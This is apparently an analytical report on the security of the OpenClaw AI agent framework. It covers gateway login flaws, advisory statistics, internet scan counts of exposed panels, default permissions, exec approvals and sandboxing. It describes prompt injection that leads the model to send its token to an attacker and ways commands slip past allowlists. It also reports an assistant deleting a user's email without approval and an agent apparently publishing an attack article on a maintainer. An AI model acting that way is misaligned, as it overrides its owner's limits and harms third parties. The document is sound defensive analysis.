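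The table shows how long it would take to try every value at 300 guesses per second, the speed Luz reached when no limit applied, and at ten guesses per minute, roughly what an attacker at one address could manage under the gateway's normal limit.

| Secret | Possible values | At 300 guesses per second | At 10 guesses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible character | 94 | Under half a second | Under 10 minutes |
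| Four digits | 10,000 | 33 seconds | 17 hours |
| A password from a list of 100,000 common ones | 100,000 | Under 6 minutes | 7 days |
| Eight random lowercase letters | 2.1 × 10^11 | 22 years | About 40,000 years |
| 32 random bytes | 1.2 × 10^77 | 1.2 × 10^67 years | 2 × 10^70 years |

On average, an attacker finds the secret in half the time shown. The guessing limit helps most with secrets of moderate strength. It extends the time needed to guess a common password from a few minutes to days, which gives the owner a chance to notice. It does little to protect a one-character token, and a secret of 32 random bytes is strong enough without it.

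Length alone does not make a secret strong. The ClawJacked script would have taken years to guess eight random letters, but it would have guessed an eight-letter word near the top of a list of common passwords within a second.

### The 470 advisories

These failures were among the first of many. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University, classifies 470 security advisories, or public notices of flaws, published between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They came in three waves: the first 73 from a coordinated audit, another 150 in the last twelve days of February, and 247 more in March and the first half of April.

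The gateway's WebSocket interface accounted for the largest group of advisories, 121 (25.7%). Seven were critical and 47 high in severity, the most of any part of the system. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the gateway accounted for 40, fewer than the 46 about the rules that decide which shell commands may run.

The number of advisories depends on how hard people look for flaws as well as how many exist, and researchers were looking at OpenClaw very hard in those months. It is also a poor measure of how many gateways an attacker could have taken over, because many flaws require a particular setting or some existing access. The high share of serious findings about the gateway is more informative, because every client has to go through the gateway.

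Analysis of individual advisories shows that two parts of OpenClaw besides the control panel also accepted a gateway address without checking it. One was a tool that the model can call. If a prompt injection led the model to supply an attacker's address, OpenClaw would connect to that address and send its token as part of the login. The developers fixed these paths separately. Suwansathit and colleagues showed that an attacker could combine vulnerabilities rated only moderate or high in severity to get from one of the model's tool calls to running commands on the host.

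Messaging channels had 119 advisories, almost as many as the gateway. An owner can restrict an assistant to a list of approved senders, and 13 of the advisories in the February snapshot concerned ways around that list. In several channels, OpenClaw checked the list against a name that senders can change. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could pass as an approved user with that ID. On Telegram, anyone who claimed a username that an approved user had given up would inherit the approval. The fix in both cases was to accept only the permanent ID that the service assigns to each account.

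Ten more advisories concerned webhooks, the requests that services such as Twilio send to notify a gateway of new messages. The gateway should verify a signature on each request, but in several cases it accepted unverified requests, often because of an exception for connections from the local machine or a proxy. For Twilio, this exception was a documented option that the developers had described as "less secure".

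Suwansathit and colleagues trace this pattern to the developers spreading security decisions across the program. Each channel and connection path had its own rules for whom to accept, with no shared component to apply them. ClawJacked fits this explanation because the code for device pairing and the code for limiting guesses separately trusted 127.0.0.1, so fixing one would not have fixed the other.

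### What changed in the login checks

The developers had begun to tighten access before the first reports of exposed panels drew wide attention. Fogel and Cohen found seven security changes in the project's version history between January 13 and 26. The first closed a way around the login for Tailscale users. On January 26 the developers fixed the proxy error, required a token or password by default and removed the "none" mode. Owners received these changes in version 2026.1.29, which also fixed CVE-2026-25253.

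The "none" mode still exists. OpenClaw's October 2026 documentation leaves it out of the list of login modes but still explains how a gateway behaves in that mode. For example, the gateway turns away visitors who arrive through Tailscale's public Funnel service. Some owners can apparently still run a private gateway without a login, but by default, a gateway with no valid way to log in now refuses connections.

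When it starts, the gateway also rejects blank tokens and passwords, the words "undefined" and "null" (which a faulty script can insert by accident), and the placeholder values in published examples. It accepts other short secrets. OpenClaw's security audit, a command that the owner has to run, warns if the token or password has fewer than 24 characters. An owner who never runs it could use a one-character token without seeing a warning. The warning is based on length, so a long but predictable phrase would not trigger it.

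Wrong guesses from a website in the owner's browser can now trigger a lockout, even over a local connection, which closes the main gap behind ClawJacked. The gateway still never locks out other local programs, but it delays its response after each wrong guess. OpenClaw acknowledges that this does not stop a program that opens many connections at once, because the gateway checks each guess before the delay begins.

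The gateway also still approves devices on the same machine automatically, so a program that connects directly and has the token becomes a paired device without a prompt. OpenClaw describes the ability to reach the loopback address as "a trust boundary in its own right", so owners who run untrusted software on the gateway's machine can't rely on pairing to keep that software out.

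## What the internet scans counted

An internet scan can find a control panel without passing any of these login checks, because the gateway sends the panel's page to anyone who requests it, and the page then asks for a token or password. A company that requests the page from millions of addresses therefore learns where the panels are, but not how many of them a stranger could use.

The counts published in 2026 range from two panels on January 11 to more than half a million. Some of the difference is real growth, because OpenClaw went from almost no users to a great many within weeks. The rest depends on how each company recognized a panel, how long it kept counting, and whether it counted panels or addresses.

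### How a scan recognizes a panel

A scanner works through the public addresses in the older IPv4 system, which has at most 4.3 billion. It tries to open a connection on a chosen port, requests a web page if something answers, and compares the response with known features of the panel. The newer IPv6 system has far too many addresses to check one by one, so the counts usually miss gateways that are reachable only over IPv6.

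The easiest feature to check is the page title, which contains the product's name. A title search still works if the owner changes the port or puts a proxy in front of the gateway. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* calls it the most straightforward and reliable method, since owners rarely change the title. But the developers changed it twice in one week. Censys counted 21,639 panels on January 31 with Clawdbot or Moltbot in their titles, which left out any panel that already used the OpenClaw name introduced the day before.

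Scanners can also use a fingerprint, a short code computed from part of the response, such as the page, its headers or its icon. Identical content gives the same code, so scanners can compare millions of pages quickly. A small change to the page usually gives a different code, so a company needs a fingerprint for each release and misses panels running releases that are not on its list. Hunt.io tried several kinds of fingerprint on its own data from the gateway's usual ports. Header fingerprints found 8,260 panels, almost the same as the 8,258 that the title search had found on the default port. Page fingerprints found only 6,801, and a variant that tolerates small changes to the page added 38.

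SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 instances. It then searched by icon, which changes less often than the page, and found 40,214. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* presents the increase as growth observed during 24 hours of research. Some of it may have been growth, but the company had also switched search methods. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 instances showed an active control panel. The company doesn't explain the other 16,700 or so, which could include gateways that had gone offline and modified copies of the software that kept the icon.

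A scan limited to the default port is fast enough to repeat every day, but it misses the roughly half of panels that use other ports. An open default port alone also doesn't prove that a host is running a panel, because any program can use that port.

All these methods can count one gateway more than once. If an owner publishes port 18789 and also runs a reverse proxy on port 443 of the same server, a search across all ports finds two panels. A database that lists domain names as well as IP addresses may hold a third record. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances were on 28,663 IP addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Some of those servers may have run several gateways, so the number of separate installations was probably between the two figures.

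### The published counts

A single researcher made the earliest count. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit research organization that catalogs attacks on AI systems, dates it to January 25 and says only that it found "hundreds" of exposed control interfaces. MITRE doesn't name the researcher, but the case matches the work of Jamieson O'Reilly, who found more than 1,800, according to the blog HackingPassion.

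SecurityScorecard's figures changed while the press was reporting them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the first figures. The current edition of the company's report gives larger ones and refers readers to a dashboard that refreshes every 15 minutes. Penligent, a security company, cites press reports that the dashboard's count passed 135,000 instances and later 220,000.

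The longest series comes from Censys. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its first count, from six days after the first release with a control panel, and its highest, from three months after that release. The newest count is in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026), an October 13 article about Censys's annual report. The report's data on AI software end in July, before the release of OpenClaw 2.0.

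| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Censys, in Pogorelec | 2 | Exposed panels |
| January 25 | A researcher, probably O'Reilly, in MITRE | Hundreds | Exposed control interfaces |
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Panels with either of the first two names in the title |
| February 3 (published) | Hunt.io | About 17,500 | Panels with any of the three names in the title, on any port |
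| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight, in Cruz | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances seen on the default port on at least one day |
| February 9 (published) | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | Instances with a matching icon, on 28,663 addresses |
| February, later edition | SecurityScorecard | 42,900 | Addresses with an exposed panel |
| After the February 9 report | SecurityScorecard's dashboard, in Penligent | Over 135,000, then over 220,000 | Instances on a live dashboard |
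| April 7 | Censys, in Pogorelec | 85,478 | Exposed panels |
| July | Censys, in Sabin | Over 54,000 | Exposed panels |

A public watchboard, a website that lists exposed instances, gave about 250,000 and later more than 600,000.

In late January, the date of a scan affected the count as much as the method did. Censys's count of panels rose from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Bitsight's daily count nearly tripled between January 27 and 28, rising by 177%.

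In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, the company's vice president of threat intelligence, explains that the number of exposed systems is normally highest in the first scan for a flaw and then falls as owners install the fix. In this case it rose because new users arrived faster than existing ones secured their gateways.

By July the trend had reversed, at least in Censys's data. The number of panels fell 37% in roughly three months, from 85,478 to about 54,000, if Censys counted the same way both times. Many people who tried the software in the winter may have deleted their rented servers, and others may have moved their panels behind a private network or a tunnel. A scan can't distinguish the two, since the address stops responding in both cases. The fall is more striking because the gateway has listened on all interfaces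 by default in most containers since April.

The owners of some exposed panels probably no longer use them. Censys also tracked four older business products from January 2024 to May 2026 and found that the share of servers running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. According to Pogorelec, these are probably abandoned installations that nobody will upgrade. A forgotten OpenClaw server would likewise stay in the counts until its owner stopped paying for it.

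### Daily and cumulative counts

A daily count gives the number of panels online on one day. A cumulative count, which never falls, gives the number seen at least once over a period. Suppose 10,000 panels are online every day, and each day 1,000 owners delete their servers and 1,000 new owners start one. Over 13 days, the length of Bitsight's study, each daily scan would find 10,000 panels, but the cumulative count would reach 22,000.

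Bitsight's figure of over 30,000 is cumulative, as Cruz states. An earlier figure came from Groma, Bitsight's general scanner, which checks hundreds of ports and takes a long time to cover the internet. Cruz warns that the roughly 350 instances Groma found on January 27 were only those it reached that day. To get a proper daily figure, Bitsight built a separate probe that checked the default port and could cover the internet in a few hours.

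A cumulative count rises when an existing owner's address changes. If an owner deletes a cloud server and sets up the assistant again on a new one, the new server usually has a different address, and the scanner counts a second panel. The same happens when a home internet provider assigns its customer a new address.

A live dashboard is harder to interpret because its total depends on how long it keeps an entry after the panel stops answering. If old entries stay, the total grows like a cumulative count, which would help explain how SecurityScorecard's dashboard could pass 220,000 when the highest figure in Censys's published series is 85,478. Counting every port separately would also raise the total, and there may be other causes.

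Tunnels, by contrast, can hide panels from scans. A scanner that checks numerical addresses finds the tunnel company's server, which usually shows a website only if the request includes its name. To find the panel, the scanner has to get that name from another source, such as the public logs of HTTPS certificates. SecurityScorecard used these logs among other records and found 416 domain names associated with OpenClaw. It also found 460 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which relays traffic between visitors and the real servers. An unknown number of other panels may have names that scanners haven't found.

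Some of the panels are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to record what attackers try. Cruz quotes researchers who put one on port 18789. A good decoy has the same title and icon as a real panel, so it looks the same in a simple scan. SecurityScorecard wrote that its results were not test instances or honeypots, but didn't explain how it had checked. None of the companies estimated how many decoys it had counted, although decoys are unlikely to make up a large share of tens of thousands of panels.

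### Reachable, open, outdated, exploitable and broken into

Headlines about these counts often confuse five different quantities:

- panels that are reachable from the internet
- panels that are reachable without a login
- panels that run a version with a known flaw
- panels that an attacker could take over in practice
- panels that someone has broken into

Suppose an owner rents a server, chooses lan mode, keeps the random token from the setup wizard and installs no updates after mid-January. Every scan that covers the port counts this panel as reachable, although a stranger who opens it is asked for the token. A company that judges by version also counts it as vulnerable, because its version contains CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that let a malicious link steal the token. But nobody has broken in, and an attacker could exploit the flaw only by getting the owner to open such a link. Scanning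 the server doesn't reveal who the owner is.

Of the five, the scans measured only reachability well.

Censys came closest to measuring how many panels had no login. It reported that most of the panels it saw on January 31 still required a token to view or use anything, but gave no percentage. O'Reilly found eight fully open panels by hand, but the number examined is unknown, so they don't give a proportion either. A scanner could find out by trying to connect to every gateway, but connecting to an open one would give it the owner's powers over someone else's computer. Bitsight avoided this by testing attacks only on its own installation. A scan of the page also can't distinguish a 32-byte random token from the one-letter token that Cruz successfully set up in that test.

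A panel's page title roughly indicates whether its version has a known flaw. The first release under the OpenClaw name also fixed CVE-2026-25253, so a panel with an older name was almost certainly unpatched. In Hunt.io's data from early February, 91% of panels had an older name. In SecurityScorecard's data, published six days later, 78% did (18,328 of 23,505). The Moltbot name lasted only about three days, yet Cruz found that the number of panels using it kept rising afterwards, and could not explain why people were still installing it. A panel with the new name could still be vulnerable, because the flaw behind ClawJacked, an attack in which a website guessed the password, remained until version 2026.2.25.

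It is much harder to know how many panels an attacker could take over in practice. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances, and later 15,200, as vulnerable to remote code execution. Turner compared such a flaw to an open door that gives an attacker with no access "a straight path" into the system. The company's report names three flaws, and by its own descriptions none of them lets a stranger in who knows only the panel's address:

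- **CVE-2026-25253** requires the owner to click a malicious link.
- **CVE-2026-25157** is in the macOS app and depends on a malicious project path. Nearly all the addresses in Hunt.io's sample belonged to hosting companies, whose customers mostly rent Linux servers.
- **CVE-2026-24763** lets a command escape from the Docker sandbox, so the attacker must first get the assistant to run a command.

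The flagged instances are therefore better described as panels running old software. Some were easy to take over for other reasons, such as mistaken trust in reverse proxies or the old mode with no login, but the company did not count those separately. The number of panels that strangers could take over directly in February 2026 is unknown, and could be far below 12,812 if most owners had set a strong token.

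These scans don't show whether someone has already broken in. In MITRE's case, the researcher showed that a break-in was possible by reading credentials for connected applications from an exposed assistant's configuration file, then using the chat to gain administrator access inside its container. SecurityScorecard linked many instances to earlier breaches, but that link can rest on the hosting company's history alone. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, an article on Censys's annual report, notes Censys's caution that exposure doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised. Sabin includes a similar warning.

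Much of the coverage left out these distinctions. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives the number of instances flagged as vulnerable as though it were the number exposed, which was far higher, and attributes "full system access" to all of them. SecurityScorecard's own summary had used the same phrase about all 42,900 addresses, although the company had not tested what a visitor to each panel could do.

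### The figure of 63%

The most widely repeated statistic about OpenClaw's security is also one of the least clear. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported that SecurityScorecard had classified 63% of observed deployments as exploitable. Infosecurity Magazine used the word "vulnerable" for the same percentage. Both articles also gave the figure of 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, which is not 63% of any total that the company published:

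| Total | Size | 12,812 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Instances with a matching icon | 40,214 | 31.9% |
| Unique addresses | 28,663 | 44.7% |
| Instances found by title | 24,034 | 53.3% |
| Instances with an active panel | 23,505 | 54.5% |

The total would have to be about 20,300 for the 63% to fit. Neither article gives a total or defines what the percentage covers, and the 63% figure is missing from the current edition of SecurityScorecard's report. That edition gives 35.4% instead, which matches 15,200 divided by 42,900.

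The new percentage has a smaller problem because it divides instances by addresses. An address with two panels could count twice in the numerator but only once in the denominator, which would make the share too high. The same calculation with the first set of numbers gives 44.7%. If the company's method stayed the same, the share it flagged fell from 45% to 35% between editions, while the number of flagged instances rose by about 2,400.

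The 63% may have measured something broader than remote code execution, such as the share of panels with any known flaw. The current edition counts more than 24,000 instances associated with known CVEs, separately from the 15,200, and 24,000 is about 60% of 40,214. The 63% may instead reflect old versions. The 18,328 panels with an older name are 64% of the 28,663 addresses, though this again mixes panels with addresses. Infosecurity Magazine reports only 1,493 instances correlated with known vulnerabilities, which fits neither guess. Unless SecurityScorecard publishes its definition, the 63% can't be used as evidence of how many gateways an attacker could have taken over.

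According to Hinton, Censys could identify the release running on 89% of the servers it counted for n8n, a program for automating tasks between online services. Of those, 76% had a release with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher and disclosed between December 2025 and May 2026. Excluding flaws that need particular settings left the share at 75.9%. A usable statistic of this kind needs to specify the group being counted, the severity of the flaws and whether settings matter, as these figures do. The figures describe only the versions in use and don't measure successful attacks.

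### How reliable the counters are

Every company with a large count in the table sells security products or data, and a high number brings it press coverage and customers. This commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss the counts, because the companies have the equipment to scan the whole internet and rivals can check their totals.

Three companies searched for panels by title within about ten days and found similar numbers: 21,639, about 17,500 and 24,034. The highest count is less than 40% above the lowest, even though the number of panels was changing quickly and Censys left out one of the three names. Together, the counts are good evidence that at least about 20,000 panels were reachable around the start of February.

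SecurityScorecard's larger numbers deserve less confidence. Its report appears to combine figures from different moments without dating them. It gives the number of unique addresses found by the icon search as 1,644 in one place and 4,574 in another, while the company told the press 28,663. The report's breakdown of the 4,574 addresses by hosting company adds up to about 156%. It also links 53,300 instances to earlier breaches, which is more than its 42,900 addresses, while the first edition linked 549. The totals may still be right, but an outsider can't reproduce them.

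Hunt.io's count agrees well with the others, but its claim that all the panels it counted were vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253 is wrong. About 1,500 of them already had the OpenClaw name and so ran a fixed version.

Censys and Hunt.io found the most panels in the United States, with China second, but SecurityScorecard found the most in China, with 37%. The order may have changed as the software spread in China, or the companies' scans may not cover Chinese networks equally well.

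A world map of terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015 was widely shared as a map of OpenClaw instances in the first days after the software became popular. Cruz noticed that it had dense clusters in regions where Bitsight rarely sees exposed systems and few points where Bitsight would expect many.

Academic papers have repeated some of the least certain numbers. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of AI agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, repeats a late-March figure of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances, over 15,000 of them exploitable. Censys counted 85,478 panels shortly afterwards, about a sixth as many. The exploitable count is close to the 15,200 that SecurityScorecard flagged in February, so someone may have combined an old count of vulnerable panels with a new total. The paper also gives the name ClawJacked to CVE-2026-25253, which is a different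 flaw. It therefore adds little support to the half-million figure.

Censys's numbers are the best available for the period since April, because one company produced both counts, with data from before and after the peak, but they are not exact. In July, Cybersecurity Dive reported from a preview of the annual report that Censys had found about 183,000 addresses with exposed AI services in October 2025. The final report gave 164,088 for the same month, about 10% lower. Censys may have narrowed its list of products or improved its method of recognizing them. A similar revision to the OpenClaw count would still put the number of public panels in July in the tens of thousands.

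### Other exposed AI software

Other AI software is exposed to the internet as well as OpenClaw. An October 14 report by Censys (2026) covers 44 AI-related products, including model servers, databases and tools for connecting AI to other services. Censys found them on 267,915 addresses in July, 63% more than nine months earlier. This 63% is a growth rate and is unrelated to SecurityScorecard's figure.

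The most exposed product was n8n, with 113,926 servers. OpenClaw came second with about half as many, roughly a fifth of the total, although it had no control panel until that January. For comparison, Censys found about 134,000 hosts running industrial control systems, which operate things like pumps and power lines. That number had grown by only about 4% in two and a half years.

The best-known comparison is with Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Vulners' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* summarizes a joint investigation by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne. Its count is more than three times the July figure for OpenClaw, but the two may not be comparable. The 175,000 are "unique" hosts, which often means the count is cumulative. Ollama is probably among the 44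 products in Censys's annual report, since the list includes model servers. If so, it must have had fewer hosts than OpenClaw in July.

The number of servers is also a poor guide to the harm a stranger could do with each one. Ollama does not require a login by default, so a stranger can normally use an exposed server at once, but mainly to run models at the owner's expense. An n8n server stores the credentials for the services it connects. Most exposed OpenClaw panels require a token, and a stranger who has it can make the assistant run commands on the server and use the owner's accounts.

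## What the assistant may do without asking

A stranger who gets past the gateway's login can use every permission the owner has given the assistant. The same permissions apply when the model mishandles an ordinary instruction from the owner, so they matter even if no outsider can reach the gateway.

OpenClaw's defaults limit access much more tightly than they limit what the assistant can do with an accepted instruction. An ordinary installation listens only on loopback, and most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, so OpenClaw's description of its defaults as conservative is fair for access.

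### The defaults for a single owner

The table shows what an owner gets by installing OpenClaw on an ordinary computer and changing nothing afterwards.

| Capability | Default | What the owner must set up first | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands on the gateway's machine | On, with no prompt | Nothing | 2026.4.2 (early April) and later |
| Reading and changing files | On | Nothing | Coding profile, since March |
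| Controlling a browser | Off in the coding profile, on in the full profile | Remote debugging in Chrome, for the owner's own signed-in browser | 2026.3.13 (mid-March) for the signed-in browser |
| Sending messages across conversations and services | On for any agent with the message tool | Each messaging account | October documentation |
| Reading and messaging other agents' sessions | On for any agent outside a sandbox | A second agent | Documentation since version 2.0 |
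| Reading email | Off | A mail account | 2.0 (August 30) |
| Reading health data from an iPhone | Off | Two separate settings | 2.0 |
| Sandbox | Off | Docker or another sandbox program | 2.0 |

Under these defaults, each capability is either available without a prompt or missing until the owner connects something. OpenClaw calls the shell default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". Its security audit command warns about the setting, but an earlier version of the documentation describes it as OpenClaw's chosen default for a trusted personal assistant.

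The shell tool makes some of the other entries less meaningful. A command can open any file that the owner's user account can open, which may include a mail program's local copy of the inbox, so an assistant with no email connection may still be able to read mail. Removing the file-editing tools also does little while the shell tool remains, and the security audit warns owners who do this without a sandbox.

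OpenClaw version 2026.3.13 let the assistant control the Chrome window that the owner already uses. Once the owner has turned on Chrome's remote debugging for this, the assistant can act on any website where the owner is logged in, including webmail, without a separate connection to each one. Version 2.0 lets the owner limit the assistant to selected tabs.

Default access to other agents' sessions affects owners who run several assistants on one gateway, perhaps one for work and one that reads public web pages. A sandboxed agent can see only its own session and those it has started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts. OpenClaw's July 2026 security page does not mention this default. The developers may have widened it around version 2.0 or only begun documenting it then.

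### Tool profiles

Two separate settings control whether the assistant can run a command. The tool profile determines which tools the gateway offers to the model, and rules called exec approvals determine which commands the shell tool may run.

OpenClaw has four profiles: minimal, messaging, coding and full. Each is a starting list of tools, which the owner can add to or remove from. The minimal profile contains little more than a status report. The messaging profile is for an assistant that chats and sends messages, and the coding profile is for one that works with files and runs commands. The browser and the message tool belong to separate groups, so an agent can have the shell without either.

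The profile applies before the approval rules. With the messaging profile, the model has no shell tool to call, even if the rules would allow every command. The coding profile includes a shell tool, and the approval rules then determine which commands the model can run.

### Approval prompts and allowlists

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in its November 2026 version, describes five modes for commands on the owner's machine:

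| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| deny | The gateway blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs only if it matches a list of permitted commands |
| ask | It runs if it matches the list, and otherwise the owner gets a prompt |
| auto | It runs if it matches the list, and otherwise a language model reviews it and may pass it to the owner |
| full (the default) | It runs |

Suppose an owner has chosen ask mode and tells the assistant to free up disk space. The model proposes a command that deletes old log files:

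1. The gateway identifies the program in the command and looks for it on the allowlist. If the command joins several programs together, every one of them has to match.
2. The deletion program is not on the list, so the gateway sends the owner a prompt, which can appear in the control panel, on a phone or in a chat app such as Telegram.
3. The owner chooses to allow the command once, allow it always or deny it.
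4. Before running an approved command, the gateway checks that the command, its working directory and the program file are still the ones the owner approved. If something has changed, it refuses.
5. If no one can answer the prompt, the gateway blocks the command, unless the owner has chosen a different fallback.

Since version 2.0, "Allow always" covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same directory, so permission to delete logs in one folder doesn't extend to another. Rules the owner writes by hand can be much wider. An entry that names only a program permits that program with any arguments.

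In auto mode, the gateway sends the reviewing model the command, its arguments, the directory and some technical details. The reviewer can allow the command to run once, refuse it or refer it to the owner. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, which introduced the mode in mid-2026, limited the reviewer to approving low-risk commands. According to the November documentation, it can also approve medium-risk ones. Unless the owner picks another model, the reviewer is the same model that wrote the command. It doesn't see the conversation, so it can judge whether a command looks dangerous but not whether the owner asked for it.

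### Why matching the text of a command is a weak barrier

An allowlist matches program names and arguments, but the damage depends on what the program does when it runs. Interpreters are the clearest example. Python runs any code it is given, including code written inside the command itself, so an owner who allowlists Python has permitted nearly everything. OpenClaw has a setting that requires approval for commands that contain code in this way, but it is off by default. When on, it also covers forms of awk, sed, make, find and xargs, standard utilities that look harmless but can start other programs.

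The shell can also change a command after the check, because it replaces wildcards and variables with real file names before running it. GitLab has an advisory for a flaw in which OpenClaw checked the text before this replacement, so the command it approved could differ from the one that ran.

Approving a script by name does not control what the script contains. OpenClaw now records a script's contents at approval and refuses to run it if they have changed. It cannot do the same for every library the script loads, and *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw's release notes for version 2.0, warns that interpreters and changing dependencies can introduce separate behavior.

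These rules have needed repeated fixes. Suwansathit and colleagues' February snapshot contains more advisories about them than about the gateway, and the notes for version 2.0 list at least eight further fixes for commands that could bypass a check, for example because they were wrapped inside another program or used an abbreviated option. Shells allow the same command to be written in many ways, and each fix covers one of them.

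OpenClaw calls approvals guardrails and recommends a sandbox or a separate machine for a strong boundary. Approvals are more useful against honest mistakes. A model that has misunderstood the owner will normally write the command in its plainest form, which the text check will catch.

### The sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can affect, so it still helps when the gateway wrongly allows a harmful command. The tools run in a container that holds only the files the owner has shared with it.

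OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and by default commands run directly on the gateway's machine. Owners can easily believe their commands are sandboxed when they aren't. The security audit checks for installations where the owner has filled in the sandbox's Docker settings but left the sandbox off, so those settings have no effect. It also checks for setups that still rely on commands going to the sandbox by default, because the setting that selects where commands run now defaults to automatic. If an owner explicitly selects the sandbox while it is off, the command fails, which is safer than running it on the gateway's machine.

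Accounts of version 2.0 differ on whether its sandbox is new. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register, describes a new sandbox for untrusted code that is disabled by default. TechSpot wrote that sandboxing "remains off by default", which is closer to the release notes, where direct execution "remains the default". One of the flaws from around January allowed an escape from OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, so the sandbox existed before version 2.0. Version 2.0 kept the old default, and its new sandboxing features are mostly for teams. For example, an administrator can force a guest's sessions into a sandbox.

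The sandbox also has gaps. A guest's session is forced into isolation, but any further sessions it creates are not. OpenClaw checks that a file's path lies within a permitted folder before it opens the file, so the path can change between the two steps.

### How the defaults moved during 2026

At the start of the year, new installations had broad access to files and commands, including the browser control that Willison found in his own installation on February 1. Some form of prompting already existed, since depthfirst's account of CVE-2026-25253 describes the attacker turning off the prompts for dangerous commands after taking over a gateway.

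The developers tightened OpenClaw's defaults in early March. From version 2026.3.2, new local installations started with the messaging profile instead of "broad coding/system tools". The release notes list this as a breaking change, meaning one that may disrupt existing use, but it did not affect people who had already installed the program.

Owners complained. According to CoClaw (2026), a community site that analyzed the feedback on March 6, a new assistant could still talk and keep track of a conversation but could no longer act as an operator. The developers then restored the file and shell tools for new installations in a change titled *fix: default local onboarding tools profile to coding*. The change has no date, but GitHub numbers proposals in sequence. Its number, 38241, falls between the highest in the release notes for 2026.3.2, about 32,400, and the first in the notes for 2026.3.13,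 about 45,000. The restrictive default therefore probably lasted less than two weeks.

Descriptions of OpenClaw that still give the messaging profile as the default are out of date, though they may be correct for some owners because the reversal did not change profiles that installations had already stored. A related change, *Onboard: add tools profile selection*, made the setup program ask owners to choose a profile, with messaging as the fallback for automated setups.

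In early April, OpenClaw version 2026.4.2 made "YOLO mode" the default for commands on the owner's machine, so they ran without an allowlist or approval prompts. The developers had labeled the March tightening as a breaking change, but they listed this loosening among the ordinary changes, where an owner skimming the release notes for breaking changes could miss it. Within about a week, version 2026.4.7 also made the gateway listen on all interfaces by default in most containers.

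One part of the April change later became stricter. Documentation from the time of the change lists OpenClaw's fallback for unanswered prompts as "full", so a command would run if nobody could be asked. By July the fallback was to deny the command. This matters only to owners who have turned prompts on, since the default settings normally don't produce any.

When the developers introduced auto mode, they wrote that they were "not changing the default today" but might later make auto mode the default for more users. They had not done so by November.

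Version 2.0 added a choice of permissions for each session: read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, with full access reserved for administrators. It also made approval prompts easier to use with recurring jobs by letting an owner approve a scheduled command once, see how often it has run and withdraw the approval. The default did not change, and existing sessions kept their previous permissions. Owners gained many more ways to restrict the assistant over the year, but if they used none of them, it had about as much freedom in November as in February and probably prompted them less often.

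### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw published the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own report, lists 24 confirmed flaws, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The auditors used AI tools to search for flaws, and human experts reviewed the findings. Before the report came out, the developers had fixed all the flaws that needed action in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release.

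Several of the flaws involved restrictions that were lost or permissions that went stale during multi-step tasks. Suppose an owner lets a colleague use an assistant without shell access, and the assistant hands part of the colleague's request to a second agent. If the restriction does not also apply to the second agent, that agent can run commands that the first could not. A permission goes stale when the owner withdraws it during a long task but the agent keeps using it because the gateway checked only at the start.

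Two other kinds of flaw recurred. OpenClaw sometimes applied a rule to only some of its internal names for the same thing, and it sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. The notes for version 2.0 list many fixes of these kinds, without identifying which came from the audit. One fix stops scheduled jobs from using tools after their creator's account is gone, and another rejects approvals that arrive after the owner has changed the rules.

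The audit found no critical flaws, which is reassuring about the quality of the code, especially after the failures of January and February, but is little evidence about the safety of the defaults. OpenClaw's rules do not count unprompted shell commands as a vulnerability, so an audit of whether the permission system works as designed would not have reported them. The audit was also part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a program that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. OpenAI supports OpenClaw and employs its founder, Peter Steinberger, and the public account of the results comes from OpenClaw itself.

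### Harm without an attacker

In February 2026, an assistant deleted AI researcher Summer Yue's email without having been attacked, after a summary of the conversation dropped the instruction to wait for approval. The assistant followed that instruction only as long as the model could see it in the conversation. The gateway applies approval rules outside the model, so they stay in force however much of the conversation it summarizes. In ask mode, a deletion through an unlisted shell command would have triggered an approval prompt, though exec approvals do not cover every other way an assistant can reach a mailbox. The model's mistake was the immediate cause of the loss, but the assistant's permissions allowed it to delete the email.

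An assistant can also harm people other than its owner. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution that an AI agent had evidently written. An article attacking him followed, an incident Willison relayed under Shambaugh's title "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me". Willison linked the contributor's account to OpenClaw or a similar program because its profile had lobster and crab emoji, which is suggestive but not proof. It is also unclear from the account whether its owner asked for the article. If the owner didn't, the agent published an attack on a named person without anyone checking it first.

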